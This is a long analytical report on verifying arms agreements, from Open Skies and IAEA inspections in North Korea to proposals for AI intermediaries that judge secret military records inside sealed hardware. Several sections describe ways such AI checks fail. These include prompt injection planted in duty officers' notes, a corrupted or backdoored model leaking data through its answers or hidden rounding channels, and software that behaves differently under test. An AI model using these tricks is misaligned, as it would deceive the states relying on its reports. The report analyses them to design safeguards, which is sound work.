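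The charge about targeting is harder to assess. Richter replies that American experts helped certify the Russian sensors, inspected them before each flight and flew with the Russian crews. These checks covered how Russia took its pictures, but a lawful photograph of a power station can still help someone plan an attack on it. The treaty limited use of the data to the treaty's purposes but provided no way to check. Even so, leaving the treaty could reduce the danger only slightly, since Russia could photograph American infrastructure with its own satellites.

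Ten NATO members and two of the alliance's partners issued a joint statement regretting the decision. They shared the American concerns about Russia's conduct but said the treaty had "clear added value" and that they would keep carrying it out. Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia could still observe American forces in Europe, while the United States would lose its flights over Russia.

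The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. In January 2021 Russia said it would also withdraw, because the remaining members had not guaranteed that they would keep their pictures from the United States. The treaty entitled only its parties to copies, but Russia could not stop America's allies from passing theirs on. In May President Joe Biden's administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin. *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (Isachenkov, 2021) reports that President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law in June. Russia left that December.

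### What remains in 2026

The treaty still has 32 parties, and observation flights continue. A German aircraft was due to fly over Bosnia and Herzegovina in May 2026 with representatives from Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026). Bosnian specialists would first check the sensors, and the two sides would agree on the route after the team arrived. RTV SLON's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026) announced a Romanian flight for September, with the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal. All the visiting countries belong to NATO. These flights keep crews trained and the procedures in use, but Russia and the United States can no longer observe each other under the treaty.

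Commercial satellites can replace part of what the flights provided. Davis noted that their pictures were often as good as or better than those taken under the treaty. A government can also publish a commercial image without revealing what its own satellites can do. But satellites follow fixed orbits and clouds can block their cameras, whereas an aircraft can fly below the clouds along a route chosen that week. Buyers also depend on a private company and the government that licenses it.

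The larger difference is that an accused state can more easily call a satellite image old or fake, because it has not tested the satellite's camera, sent an escort or received an original negative.

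## How would an AI intermediary work?

Members of the Open Skies Treaty tested each camera together and then shared its pictures. Proposals for an AI intermediary keep the joint testing but give the evidence only to a machine.

### A model as the trusted third party

Cryptographers have long studied how people who distrust one another can compute an answer from data that each wants to keep private. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing what either owns. Each could tell an honest friend the amount, and the friend would name the richer one and forget the figures. Rival governments seldom have such a friend, but *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable AI model could sometimes fill the role. The researchers, all from Google or Google DeepMind, call their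 design a Trusted Capable Model Environment.

The parties first agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the prompt is to output "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. The inputs must be whole numbers of a fixed size, and the system blocks any output except those two words.

The model must also keep no memory between sessions, so that it can't pass one party's secret to a later user or treat a party differently because of something it saw in an earlier session. Information may enter and leave only by the agreed route, and the parties need a way to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in use. Finally, the model has to be good enough at the task for both sides to accept its mistakes.

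As an extreme case, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into its own chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each session to erase its memory. The model can answer only with a number from one to ten. They wrote in 2025 that existing technology only partly met their conditions.

### What cryptography can prove

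Cryptographers already have two ways to do without a trusted third party. In secure multi-party computation, the parties write their question as a circuit of simple logical operations. In one common method, one party encrypts the circuit and its own input, and the other runs the encrypted circuit without seeing the values inside. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

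| | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable task | A joint calculation on private data | Proving an exact statement about private data | A question in ordinary language |
| Basis for trusting the secrecy | Mathematics and, in some versions, parties that don't collude | Mathematics | Isolation, no memory and limited outputs |
| Basis for trusting the answer | Mathematics | Mathematics | Tests of the model |
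| Main cost | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit | Running the model |

Cryptography could verify part of the delegation agreement without an AI. A state could prove in zero knowledge that every listed decision in its log carries a digital signature from an authorised officer, dated before the system acted. But nobody can write a circuit for "Did the officer have a real chance to refuse?" Shumailov and colleagues concede that this limits their own design too. Ordinary language is too imprecise to turn into a mathematical function, so nobody can fully prove that a model has computed the right one.

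A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the agreed model gave a particular answer to particular data, though not that the answer was sound. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a system that took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That would be tolerable for a question asked once a week, but leading models are much larger and usually produce long reasoning before they answer, so proofs for them would take longer.

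Models can also be worse than simple programs at exact work. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a colouring scheme gave linked points in a network different colours, and it was right 35 per cent of the time. Google has since replaced that small model several times, so the result is little evidence about current models. But the researchers also found that the model wrote a correct program for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. An intermediary could leave exact matching to ordinary code and use the model only for questions that code can't handle.

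### A box and a signed plan

In 2026 a group of researchers released a working prototype called an "auditor in a box". It runs an open model, which anyone can download, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a sealed part of a processor that hides the data it is working on, even from the machine's owner. To prove which code ran there, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Changing a single line of the code would change the fingerprint.

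This proof, called attestation, ties a result to particular code. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation can't by itself show that the code deserves trust. A government that has never read the code learns only that it ran correctly. Both sides therefore need to inspect the software and test the model beforehand, and to agree on who supplies them.

Before the box runs, the two sides sign a plan that sets out the inputs, each step of the analysis and what the box may release. Each step is either ordinary code or a prompt for the model. The box never evaluates a query outside the signed scope, and both sides must sign again to change that scope. The main application in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* is commercial. An AI company wants to monitor customers' chats for dangerous uses, and the customers want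 assurance that it looks for nothing else.

The side asking the questions may also have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the need to protect both sides "mutual privacy". They discuss safety tests of commercial AI, where a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. Similarly, a state that asked about a specific exercise would reveal that it knew the exercise had taken place. Under SALT II, objecting to encrypted telemetry carried the same risk.

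One of the prototype's sample plans avoids this problem. Both sides sign a general policy, the monitoring side submits its questions privately, and a model inside the box checks each question against the policy before running it. This protects the monitoring side, but the inspected side must rely on the model to reject improper questions.

### One week's question

Suppose the two states in the running example agree to a weekly check, and State A's forces make 412 decisions of the listed kinds in one week, all in exercises. State A encrypts its records so that only the box can open them. The records include a log of the decisions, with the time, command system and type of action; a log of authorisations, with each officer's digital signature; and duty officers' notes about anything unusual. State B submits its own records, which the box examines separately.

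The signed plan contains the question "Did a human with the power to refuse authorise every listed decision before the system acted on it?" Ordinary code compares the two logs and finds that 400 decisions have a valid signature from before the system acted. The model then reads the notes on the other twelve. In one case, the data link failed and the commander approved the decision by telephone. In another, one signature covered a group of six targets. The model judges each case against the plan's definition of authorisation.

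Finally, ordinary code releases YES if all 412 decisions pass and NO otherwise, and the box then erases its memory. State B doesn't learn how many exercises took place, who can approve a strike or how often the data link fails. Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle in the information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only a result such as pass or fail.

The states could ask for a single joint answer, which would reveal less information. But a state that knew its own record was clean could still take a NO to mean that the other state's was not.

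The weekly answer depends on twelve judgements, so small error rates add up. If the model wrongly rejects one honest explanation in a hundred, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false NO in any week is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. That is about six false alarms a year. A more lenient prompt would reduce them, but the model would also miss more real violations. Setting the alarm level at a reprocessing plant involves the same trade-off. The two states would also need a way to appeal against a false NO.

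### Questions about secret software

Inspecting a command system is harder for the intermediary than matching records. The intermediary might read the system's source code and report whether any setting allows the system to fire without an approval signal. The closest test of this idea is in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), by Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. In Rowstron's system, a model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A second model, working for the side that wants the check, chooses the questions and draws an overall conclusion.

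Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the analysis. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. Two of the five questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether the paper's results appeared to come from that code. When Rowstron supplied a wrong paper, chosen at random, the system answered no to both questions for all 21 projects. With the right papers, 37 of the 42 answers were yes, as expected. Rowstron looked into the other five and thought the system was correct.

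The other three questions were matters of judgement, such as whether an average programmer would consider the code good enough for real use. None of them depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 answers (29 per cent) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He describes these as mostly borderline cases. Whether an officer had a real chance to refuse is much more like these questions than the matching ones, so a government should not assume that the good results on matching would carry over.

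### How much can one bit reveal?

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so an intermediary that gives one answer a week can release at most 52 bits a year through that output. The code that releases the answers accepts only those two words, so the limit holds even if someone has corrupted the model, provided that the hardware runs the code faithfully.

Fifty-two bits are enough to encode a location, though not a military log. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, and 29 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them. A corrupted model that gave one answer a week could therefore reveal the site of a secret command post to within a square kilometre in 29 weeks.

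To send a message this way, however, the intermediary would have to answer NO in about half of those weeks, and State A would protest every false NO. If the states tolerate at most one unexplained NO a year, the intermediary can send a message only by choosing the week in which it gives that NO, or by giving none. That leaves 53 possible messages a year, which is less than six bits. Investigating false alarms therefore limits how much secret information the intermediary can leak, as well as protecting reputations.

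An intermediary with more answers to choose from can leak more information in each one. Adding "cannot tell" to the two weekly answers, so that the intermediary could withhold a conclusion as the IAEA does, would raise the yearly limit from 52 bits to about 82. Rowstron's four answers carry two bits each, and he suggests allowing about 40 questions per session, for a limit of 80 bits. He considers this too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key, but four such sessions would allow 320 bits, so the states would also need to limit the total across sessions.

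The time an answer takes can also reveal information. Rowstron proposed a fixed delay before every answer but did not build it. Releasing a result at the same hour each week would have the same effect.

### Where the box can fail

The limit on bits applies only to the agreed output. A processor also gives off heat and radio waves, draws varying amounts of power and takes longer over some calculations than others. An attacker who measures these side channels could work out the data inside, and the state that hosts the machine is best placed to do this. Shumailov and colleagues add that the sealed mode on Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors did not keep data in memory confidential or erase it between sessions, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on.

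Companies designed this technology to protect commercial secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is good enough to start checking commercial AI models but warns that it might be "foolhardy" to assume it would hold if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Such a government would try hardest to reach military command systems.

An open model is also easier to attack. State A can download an identical copy and test thousands of wordings for a duty officer's note until one leads the model to excuse an unauthorised strike. It can then put that wording in its real records. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection. Keeping the model secret would make the attack harder to prepare, but then at least one state would have to trust a model it could not inspect.

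Rowstron accepts that an auditor can't avoid hostile text in the files it has to read. His system takes a fingerprint of every file before the audit and keeps a signed record of what the model read, so a successful attack leaves evidence. This may deter a company that could later have to produce the record in court. But the inspected party holds the detailed record, and no court could make a nuclear power hand it over.

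The box also can't verify that the records were true when they arrived. State A could leave a strike out of its log or let software sign with an officer's key, and the box would still work as agreed and answer YES. IAEA inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. The states could require a fingerprint of each log entry as soon as it was made. This would prevent later rewriting, but an entry that was false from the start would still have a valid fingerprint. Connecting the box directly to the command system would leave less room for tampering, though it's unclear whether any armed force would allow it.

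### Checking computations without an AI's judgement

Cankaya's draft describes a way to check what an AI data centre has done without relying on a sealed chip that both sides trust. Devices called network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves through the cables. For each batch of data, they calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. The other state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

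Months later, the other state can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator feeds the data into a guarded set of computers on its own premises. These check that the data match the hashes and then rerun the computations the operator says it did. If data are missing or don't match, the operator fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate.

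Random checks make this practical because the number needed to detect a given rate of misreporting doesn't depend on how many records the data centre produces. If an operator misreports a share p of its records, k checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of catching at least one false record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

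The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, because passive glass splitters can copy the light in a fibre. The inspecting state relies on the tap to calculate the hashes. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and repeats the calculation to check that nothing else is leaving. In the room where the reruns take place, Cankaya's draft calls for at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. All the sets must agree before any result comes out.

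Rerunning an AI computation exactly is hard because AI processors round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An operator could hide messages in these small differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that hiding a tenth of a bit in each token would let a cluster of 200,000 processors leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days.

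In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the rounding was repeatable in nearly all the software tested, as long as the operator recorded the hardware, the software versions, the model, how it was divided among processors and how many requests ran together. With that record, an ordinary processor could reproduce the results of several types of Nvidia chip down to the last bit. The largest full demonstration used a model with four billion parameters, and the method still needs work to make it fast.

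A rerun can confirm that a particular model produced a targeting recommendation, but not whether an officer considered the recommendation before approving it. Cankaya's draft allows "inspector agents", AI systems that read the data and judge what a computation was for, so the design doesn't avoid AI judgement entirely. The taps also miss any computer outside the monitored data centre, including one on board a drone.

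The two approaches could still be combined. If a command system's messages passed through a tapped cable, a state could not secretly delete a strike from its log before sending the log to the box, so the model would assess records backed by better evidence.

### What exists so far

The auditor in a box has run sample plans from start to finish in a real TEE. Its developers have published the code and regard it as a basic prototype. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes another prototype, which uses TEEs to run safety tests on AI models when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other. Rowstron's experiment is better evidence about a model's judgement than about secrecy, because he only simulated the TEE and sent the files to Google's model over the internet.

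Harack describes one demonstration in which the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined showed how organisations could inspect code together and run it on private data from more than one of them. The participants were willing partners, so the demonstration did not test the system against a hostile state.

The network tap that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe is still a design, though engineers have built devices that do parts of its job. The researchers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Harack proposes a highly secure neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, where rivals could check more sensitive computations, but nobody has built one. None of these researchers reports that a state has used such a system to check a rival.

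## How much must inspectors see, and how can secrets be kept from them?

The designs for an AI intermediary assume that a state will submit its records. Arms inspectors have often needed to see more than a government wanted to show. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA's first-ever request for a special inspection of undeclared sites.

### What the samples showed in North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have brought a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, notes that it did so nearly five years late, in April 1992. The next month it sent the IAEA a declaration that included an unfinished plant at Yongbyon for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korean officials said the plant had run only once, in 1990, on a few damaged fuel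 rods, and had produced about 100 grams of plutonium, roughly an eightieth of the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also took wipe samples from surfaces inside the sealed cabinets where workers handled the finished product. Albright (1994) describes in *North Korean Plutonium Production* how the results contradicted North Korea's declaration.

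One test measured how long ago the plutonium had been separated. Chemical separation removes americium, but the isotope plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(t/14.3) − 1, or about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The swipe samples indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

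Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. If both came from the same fuel, they should have contained the same proportions of plutonium isotopes, but they didn't. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA (1993)). There should have been another batch of waste somewhere that matched the plutonium, and another batch of plutonium that matched the waste.

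The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. According to Albright, the inspectors had two explanations. North Korea might have processed more fuel from an old research reactor than it admitted, which would add a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken more fuel from the newer reactor at Yongbyon, which could add several kilograms. North Korea said waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how the reactor had run could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those found in the cabinets.

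The inspectors needed to find the missing waste to tell whether there were grams or kilograms of plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

### The two sites

American satellite photographs suggested where inspectors should look. One set showed an outdoor site laid out like a nuclear waste store. Later photographs showed the same ground covered with earth and planted with trees. Another set showed a two-storey building near the separation plant, connected to it by trenches that might have held pipes. In later photographs, earth hid the building's lower storey.

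Two IAEA officials had already visited this building in September 1992, at North Korea's invitation. Their hosts told them it had one storey. The officials saw some military equipment but had no instruments that could have detected a basement.

Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping North Korea would find it easier to accept than a formal inspection. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was relying on information from another country. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the agency's safeguards agreements allow when a state's information is not enough for the agency to do its job. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite photographs in a closed session, endorsed the request on 25 February and asked Blix to report within a month.

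North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported this to the Security Council, along with its finding that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). A week later, according to another IAEA document, the agency was still offering to discuss how to protect any military secrets at the two sites.

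The Security Council invited North Korea to comply, and the United States persuaded it to suspend its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The inspectors still did not get into the two sites. In 1994 they lost another source of evidence when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor. The agency wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and measure how long they had been there. This could have shown whether an earlier load of fuel was missing. North Korea offered samples from the storage pond instead, where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from.

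In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear programme in return for two new power reactors and other benefits. Fischer writes that the deal put off inspection of the suspected waste stores for at least five years. In his view, Washington decided it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production if further production stopped.

The inspectors did much better in North Korea than in Iraq, showing within months that the state's declaration was false. They did so using material that North Korea itself had handed over, because it could alter its records but could not change the amount of americium in its plutonium. They needed further access to learn how far the declaration was from the truth, since the samples could not show this.

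### A strong right that no state has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 appears to give member states a better way into undeclared sites. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) votes to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection can't begin until enough members vote for it.

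The procedure gives the host some time to clean up. The OPCW has to name the site at least 12 hours before its team lands, and the host can then take up to 108 hours to let the team in, so five days could pass between the warning and the inspection. In the meantime, the team may check trucks leaving the site, but not personal cars. Once inside, the team has 84 hours, unless the host agrees to an extension.

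As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on an expert workshop, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites.

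The usual explanation is that an accusation is too risky for the accuser. The accuser must give its reasons, which may expose an informant or an intercepted telephone call, and the accused can respond with a challenge of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states hold back when a great power backs the violator, but this can't be the whole explanation, since no state has challenged a country without such backing either.

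An inspection that finds nothing could also leave the accuser worse off. Participants in Tucker's workshop thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a room holding chemical shells, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. They expected inspectors to find suspicious discrepancies at best. A government that had promised proof would then look foolish, and the accused could claim the inspection had cleared it.

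Members have meanwhile used less confrontational methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state seek clarification first and, if its doubts last more than 60 days, ask for a special session of all the members. The OPCW has also sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and other countries under other arrangements. Britain was still using such methods in November 2026, when it accused Russia of using riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Britain asked other members to support an OPCW effort to identify those responsible, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

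The OPCW's staff can't fill the gap because they cannot start an investigation themselves, as OPCW (2025) reminded member states in October 2025. Long disuse has also left practical arrangements incomplete. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the organisation where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies a team could use.

The right may still deter some cheating, since a government planning a secret plant can't be sure that nobody will ever invoke it. But nobody can measure this effect, and it probably weakens each time an accusation leads to no request for an inspection.

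### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

Challenge inspections include a safeguard for the host called managed access. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. It might cover equipment or let only one inspector into a laboratory. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when hosts were too helpful.

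Random selection is another form of managed access. In an invented case at Tucker's workshop, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by lot. If one room held evidence, they had a one in three chance of entering it. If three did, the chance of entering at least one was about 74 per cent. Random selection works well for identical bunkers, but rooms in a laboratory differ. Several participants thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 open doors before choosing five.

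Managed access also makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose one in five suspected sites is being used for a violation, and guilty hosts refuse entry nine times in ten. If innocent hosts also refuse three times in ten, to protect unrelated secrets, only about 43 per cent of refusals come from guilty hosts. If managed access reassures innocent hosts enough that just one in 20 refuses, that share rises to about 82 per cent. The IAEA had offered to protect North Korea's military secrets, which made its refusal harder to excuse.

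### Machines that show only a green light

The radiation that identifies the plutonium in a warhead also carries information about the warhead's design. A host therefore can't protect its secrets by covering the warhead, as it would cover a control panel with a sheet, and still prove that the warhead is real. Nuclear scientists developed information barriers to solve this problem.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons did not return to weapons, even while it was still in a secret shape. The two governments also had a legal reason to keep weapon secrets from inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states build weapons, and IAEA inspectors come from many states.

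The design put radiation detectors and a computer inside a shielded case. The computer checked whether the container held plutonium, whether its isotopes were in the proportions used in weapons, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Lights on the outside showed green for a pass and red for a failure. Engineers built prototypes, but the governments never put any weapons plutonium under the arrangement.

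Tests like these check a few general properties, called attributes. A plain lump of plutonium with the right isotopes would pass, so a green light does not prove the container holds a warhead.

Britain and Norway later tested a barrier in joint exercises. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so British scientists could not show their Norwegian colleagues anything secret. In an early exercise the countries reversed their usual roles, with Norway playing a fictional nuclear power that was dismantling a weapon and Britain playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Scientists from both countries had designed the barrier together, which helped each side understand it but did not prove that the machine they used matched the design.

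### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. Their method compares a warhead with one that the inspectors already believe is real, for example because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. It applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects.

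The inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a bank of detectors on the far side. Dense parts stop more neutrons than light parts, so the counts would normally form a shadow picture of the design. Before the test, however, the host privately loads the detectors with the negative of that picture.

Suppose both sides agree that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to 10,000 counts. If the host knows that 3,000 neutrons will reach one detector, it loads that detector with 7,000 counts beforehand. If 8,000 will reach another, it loads 2,000. After the test, every detector reads about 10,000, so the inspectors see no trace of the warhead's shape. If the host has replaced some dense metal with something lighter, 3,600 neutrons might reach the first detector, and it would read 10,600. The inspectors would notice, because chance variation at this level is only about 100 counts.

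The variation in the counts could reveal the warhead's design if the host preloaded each detector with an exact number. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average. If a detector already held exactly 7,000 counts, only the 3,000 new ones would vary, by about 55. The inspectors could repeat the test, measure the spread and calculate the 3,000 from it. The host therefore lets the preloaded counts vary in the same random way, so that every total varies by about 100 whatever the warhead's design.

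A dishonest host could load the detectors to match a fake. The host must therefore prepare two sets that should be identical, and the inspectors choose which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the one being tested. If the host has loaded one set to suit a fake, the inspectors have a one in two chance of putting that set behind the fake. The host's chance of escaping detection in ten independent rounds is less than one in a thousand.

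The detectors need no electronics. They can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there is no computer to tamper with or memory to steal. Researchers at Princeton later tested the principle on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. A real inspection would be harder, because if the host placed a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the result would not be flat and the pattern of errors would reveal something about the design. The method also depends on the first warhead being genuine, which someone has to establish another way.

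### Two fears about one machine

All these devices have to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host fears that the device will leak secrets, for instance through a hidden transmitter, while the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to give a passing result. Each has more to fear if the other builds it.

Chemical inspectors face a modest version of this problem. To protect a company's secrets, the software on the instrument they use to analyse samples can hide part of the result. At the strictest of its five settings, it shows only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents is present. According to Tucker, the chemist then can't tell whether the match is exact or partial, "or even if the machine is working properly". The workshop suggested that inspectors should instead offer to do the whole analysis in front of the host.

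Dismantling the machine that measured a warhead could give the secret away, so engineers use spare copies. The host might build ten identical machines. The inspectors take five at random to dismantle at home and choose one of the rest for the measurement. If the host has rigged one machine, there is a one in ten chance that it will be used. To be certain that a rigged machine is used, the host would have to rig all ten, and the inspectors would then have five rigged machines to examine. This method fails if the rigging is too subtle for them to find, for example inside a chip that both sides bought from the same supplier.

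With an AI intermediary, the host still fears leaking secrets and the inspector still fears being deceived. A one-bit answer largely addresses the host's fear, as long as the hardware is sound, but does nothing to address the inspector's. If State B receives YES every week for three years, it can't tell whether State A is complying, the machine is broken, or State A has corrupted it.

AI has one advantage over a warhead scanner, which may never leave the host's site once it has measured a secret. Both states can make exact copies of the model and test them for as long as they like. But examining a model's parts reveals less than examining a machine's. Engineers can read the model's billions of numbers and still be unable to predict how it will behave in every case. If someone trained it to answer YES whenever a log contained a particular phrase, it would pass every test that left out the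 phrase.

State B could also submit invented logs each week, including some that break the rules, to test whether the box catches the violations. The box would have to process these in separate sessions, with its memory erased in between, so that its answers about them could not reveal anything about the real logs. This test would expose a box that was faulty or too lenient, but not one that responded to a secret mark in State A's own records. The warhead comparison guards against that kind of trick because the inspectors choose at random which detectors go with which warhead. The same safeguard is not available to a box that judges a log, because it has no trusted log for comparison.

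### What access an AI intermediary would need

Even a trustworthy box could check only whether State A's records are correct, not whether they are complete. The IAEA caught North Korea's omission because waste and swipe samples carried traces that were independent of the state's records and hard for it to alter. An intermediary needs similar evidence, which it can get in several ways.

The intermediary could query the command system directly, presenting a simulated attack to see whether the system waits for an officer before ordering a strike. State A is unlikely to allow this on the system that controls its missiles, since a mistake could start a war. State A might instead offer a copy that is not connected to any weapon, but State B would then want proof that the copy matched the software in use. Both sides could examine one version under managed access and store its digital fingerprint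 in the box, which could later compare it with the software at command posts chosen at random. Even then, software can behave differently when it detects a test. Live queries are a good way to check a declared system, but they can't show whether a state has a hidden one.

Random sampling has the same limit, because inspectors can sample only from a list that the host writes. Some AI proposals try to draw up the list from another source. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking AI chips from the factory to hunting for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Baker and colleagues similarly propose checking that declared computing work accounts for everything a data centre could have done.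 They are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. A program that launches a strike without approval might run on a handful of ordinary processors, so counting chips would do little to verify the agreement in the running example.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggers that would start an inspection automatically when monitoring shows something unusual. No government would have to make an accusation, which is the main reason given for why challenge inspections have never been used. In the earlier example, the model produced about six false NOs a year, and six needless inspections of military command posts would soon end the agreement. If a visit required two NOs in a row, there would be about two false triggers every three years, but a state that broke the rule every other week would never set off the trigger.

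The remaining option is to send people, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Human auditors could trace the cables to see whether the box receives its data from the command system. They could also choose which command posts have their software checked, and watch an exercise. But they would leave with whatever they remembered, which is the exposure the box was meant to prevent, so it makes sense to have them inspect what surrounds the box and leave the secret records to the box itself. Auditors can still be fooled, like the two officials who stood above the hidden storey at Yongbyon.

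People inside the programme may know more than any visiting inspector. Baker and colleagues include interviews and protected whistleblower channels among their methods, and consider these simpler to set up than the technical ones. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret command system, for example, might need only a small, carefully chosen team.

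Of these remedies, only automatic triggers, visits and informants could reveal an undeclared system, and inspectors would still need the right to go there. The agreement would have to grant that right in advance, preferably with inspections going ahead by default, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state with something to hide could still refuse, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a breach in itself. State B would then have firm grounds to respond, though it would know no more about what State A was hiding than the IAEA knew about the plutonium in 1993.

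## What happens when the parties disagree about the evidence?

North Korea kept inspectors away from evidence that could have settled the argument. In other disputes, both sides had evidence but drew opposite conclusions from it. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for six years about a radar that satellites could photograph, and for longer about how powerful Soviet nuclear tests were. The United States and China are now arguing about a tremor in June 2020 that was too weak for most instruments to record. An AI intermediary's report of a violation could lead to the same kind of argument if the accused state denied it.

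### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to discuss doubts about their missile agreements. It normally met in Geneva twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner and a small team of advisers, and the proceedings stayed secret unless both sides agreed to publish them. The commission had no inspectors and no neutral chairman, and it could not rule against either side.

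Privacy made it easier to give way, because neither government had to admit a breach in public. In the 1970s the United States asked about extra silos the Soviet Union was digging at its missile fields, which might have been forbidden launchers. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch control, and the United States accepted this after watching the work continue. The Soviet Union complained about covers the United States had put over Minuteman silos during construction, and the United States later made the covers smaller.

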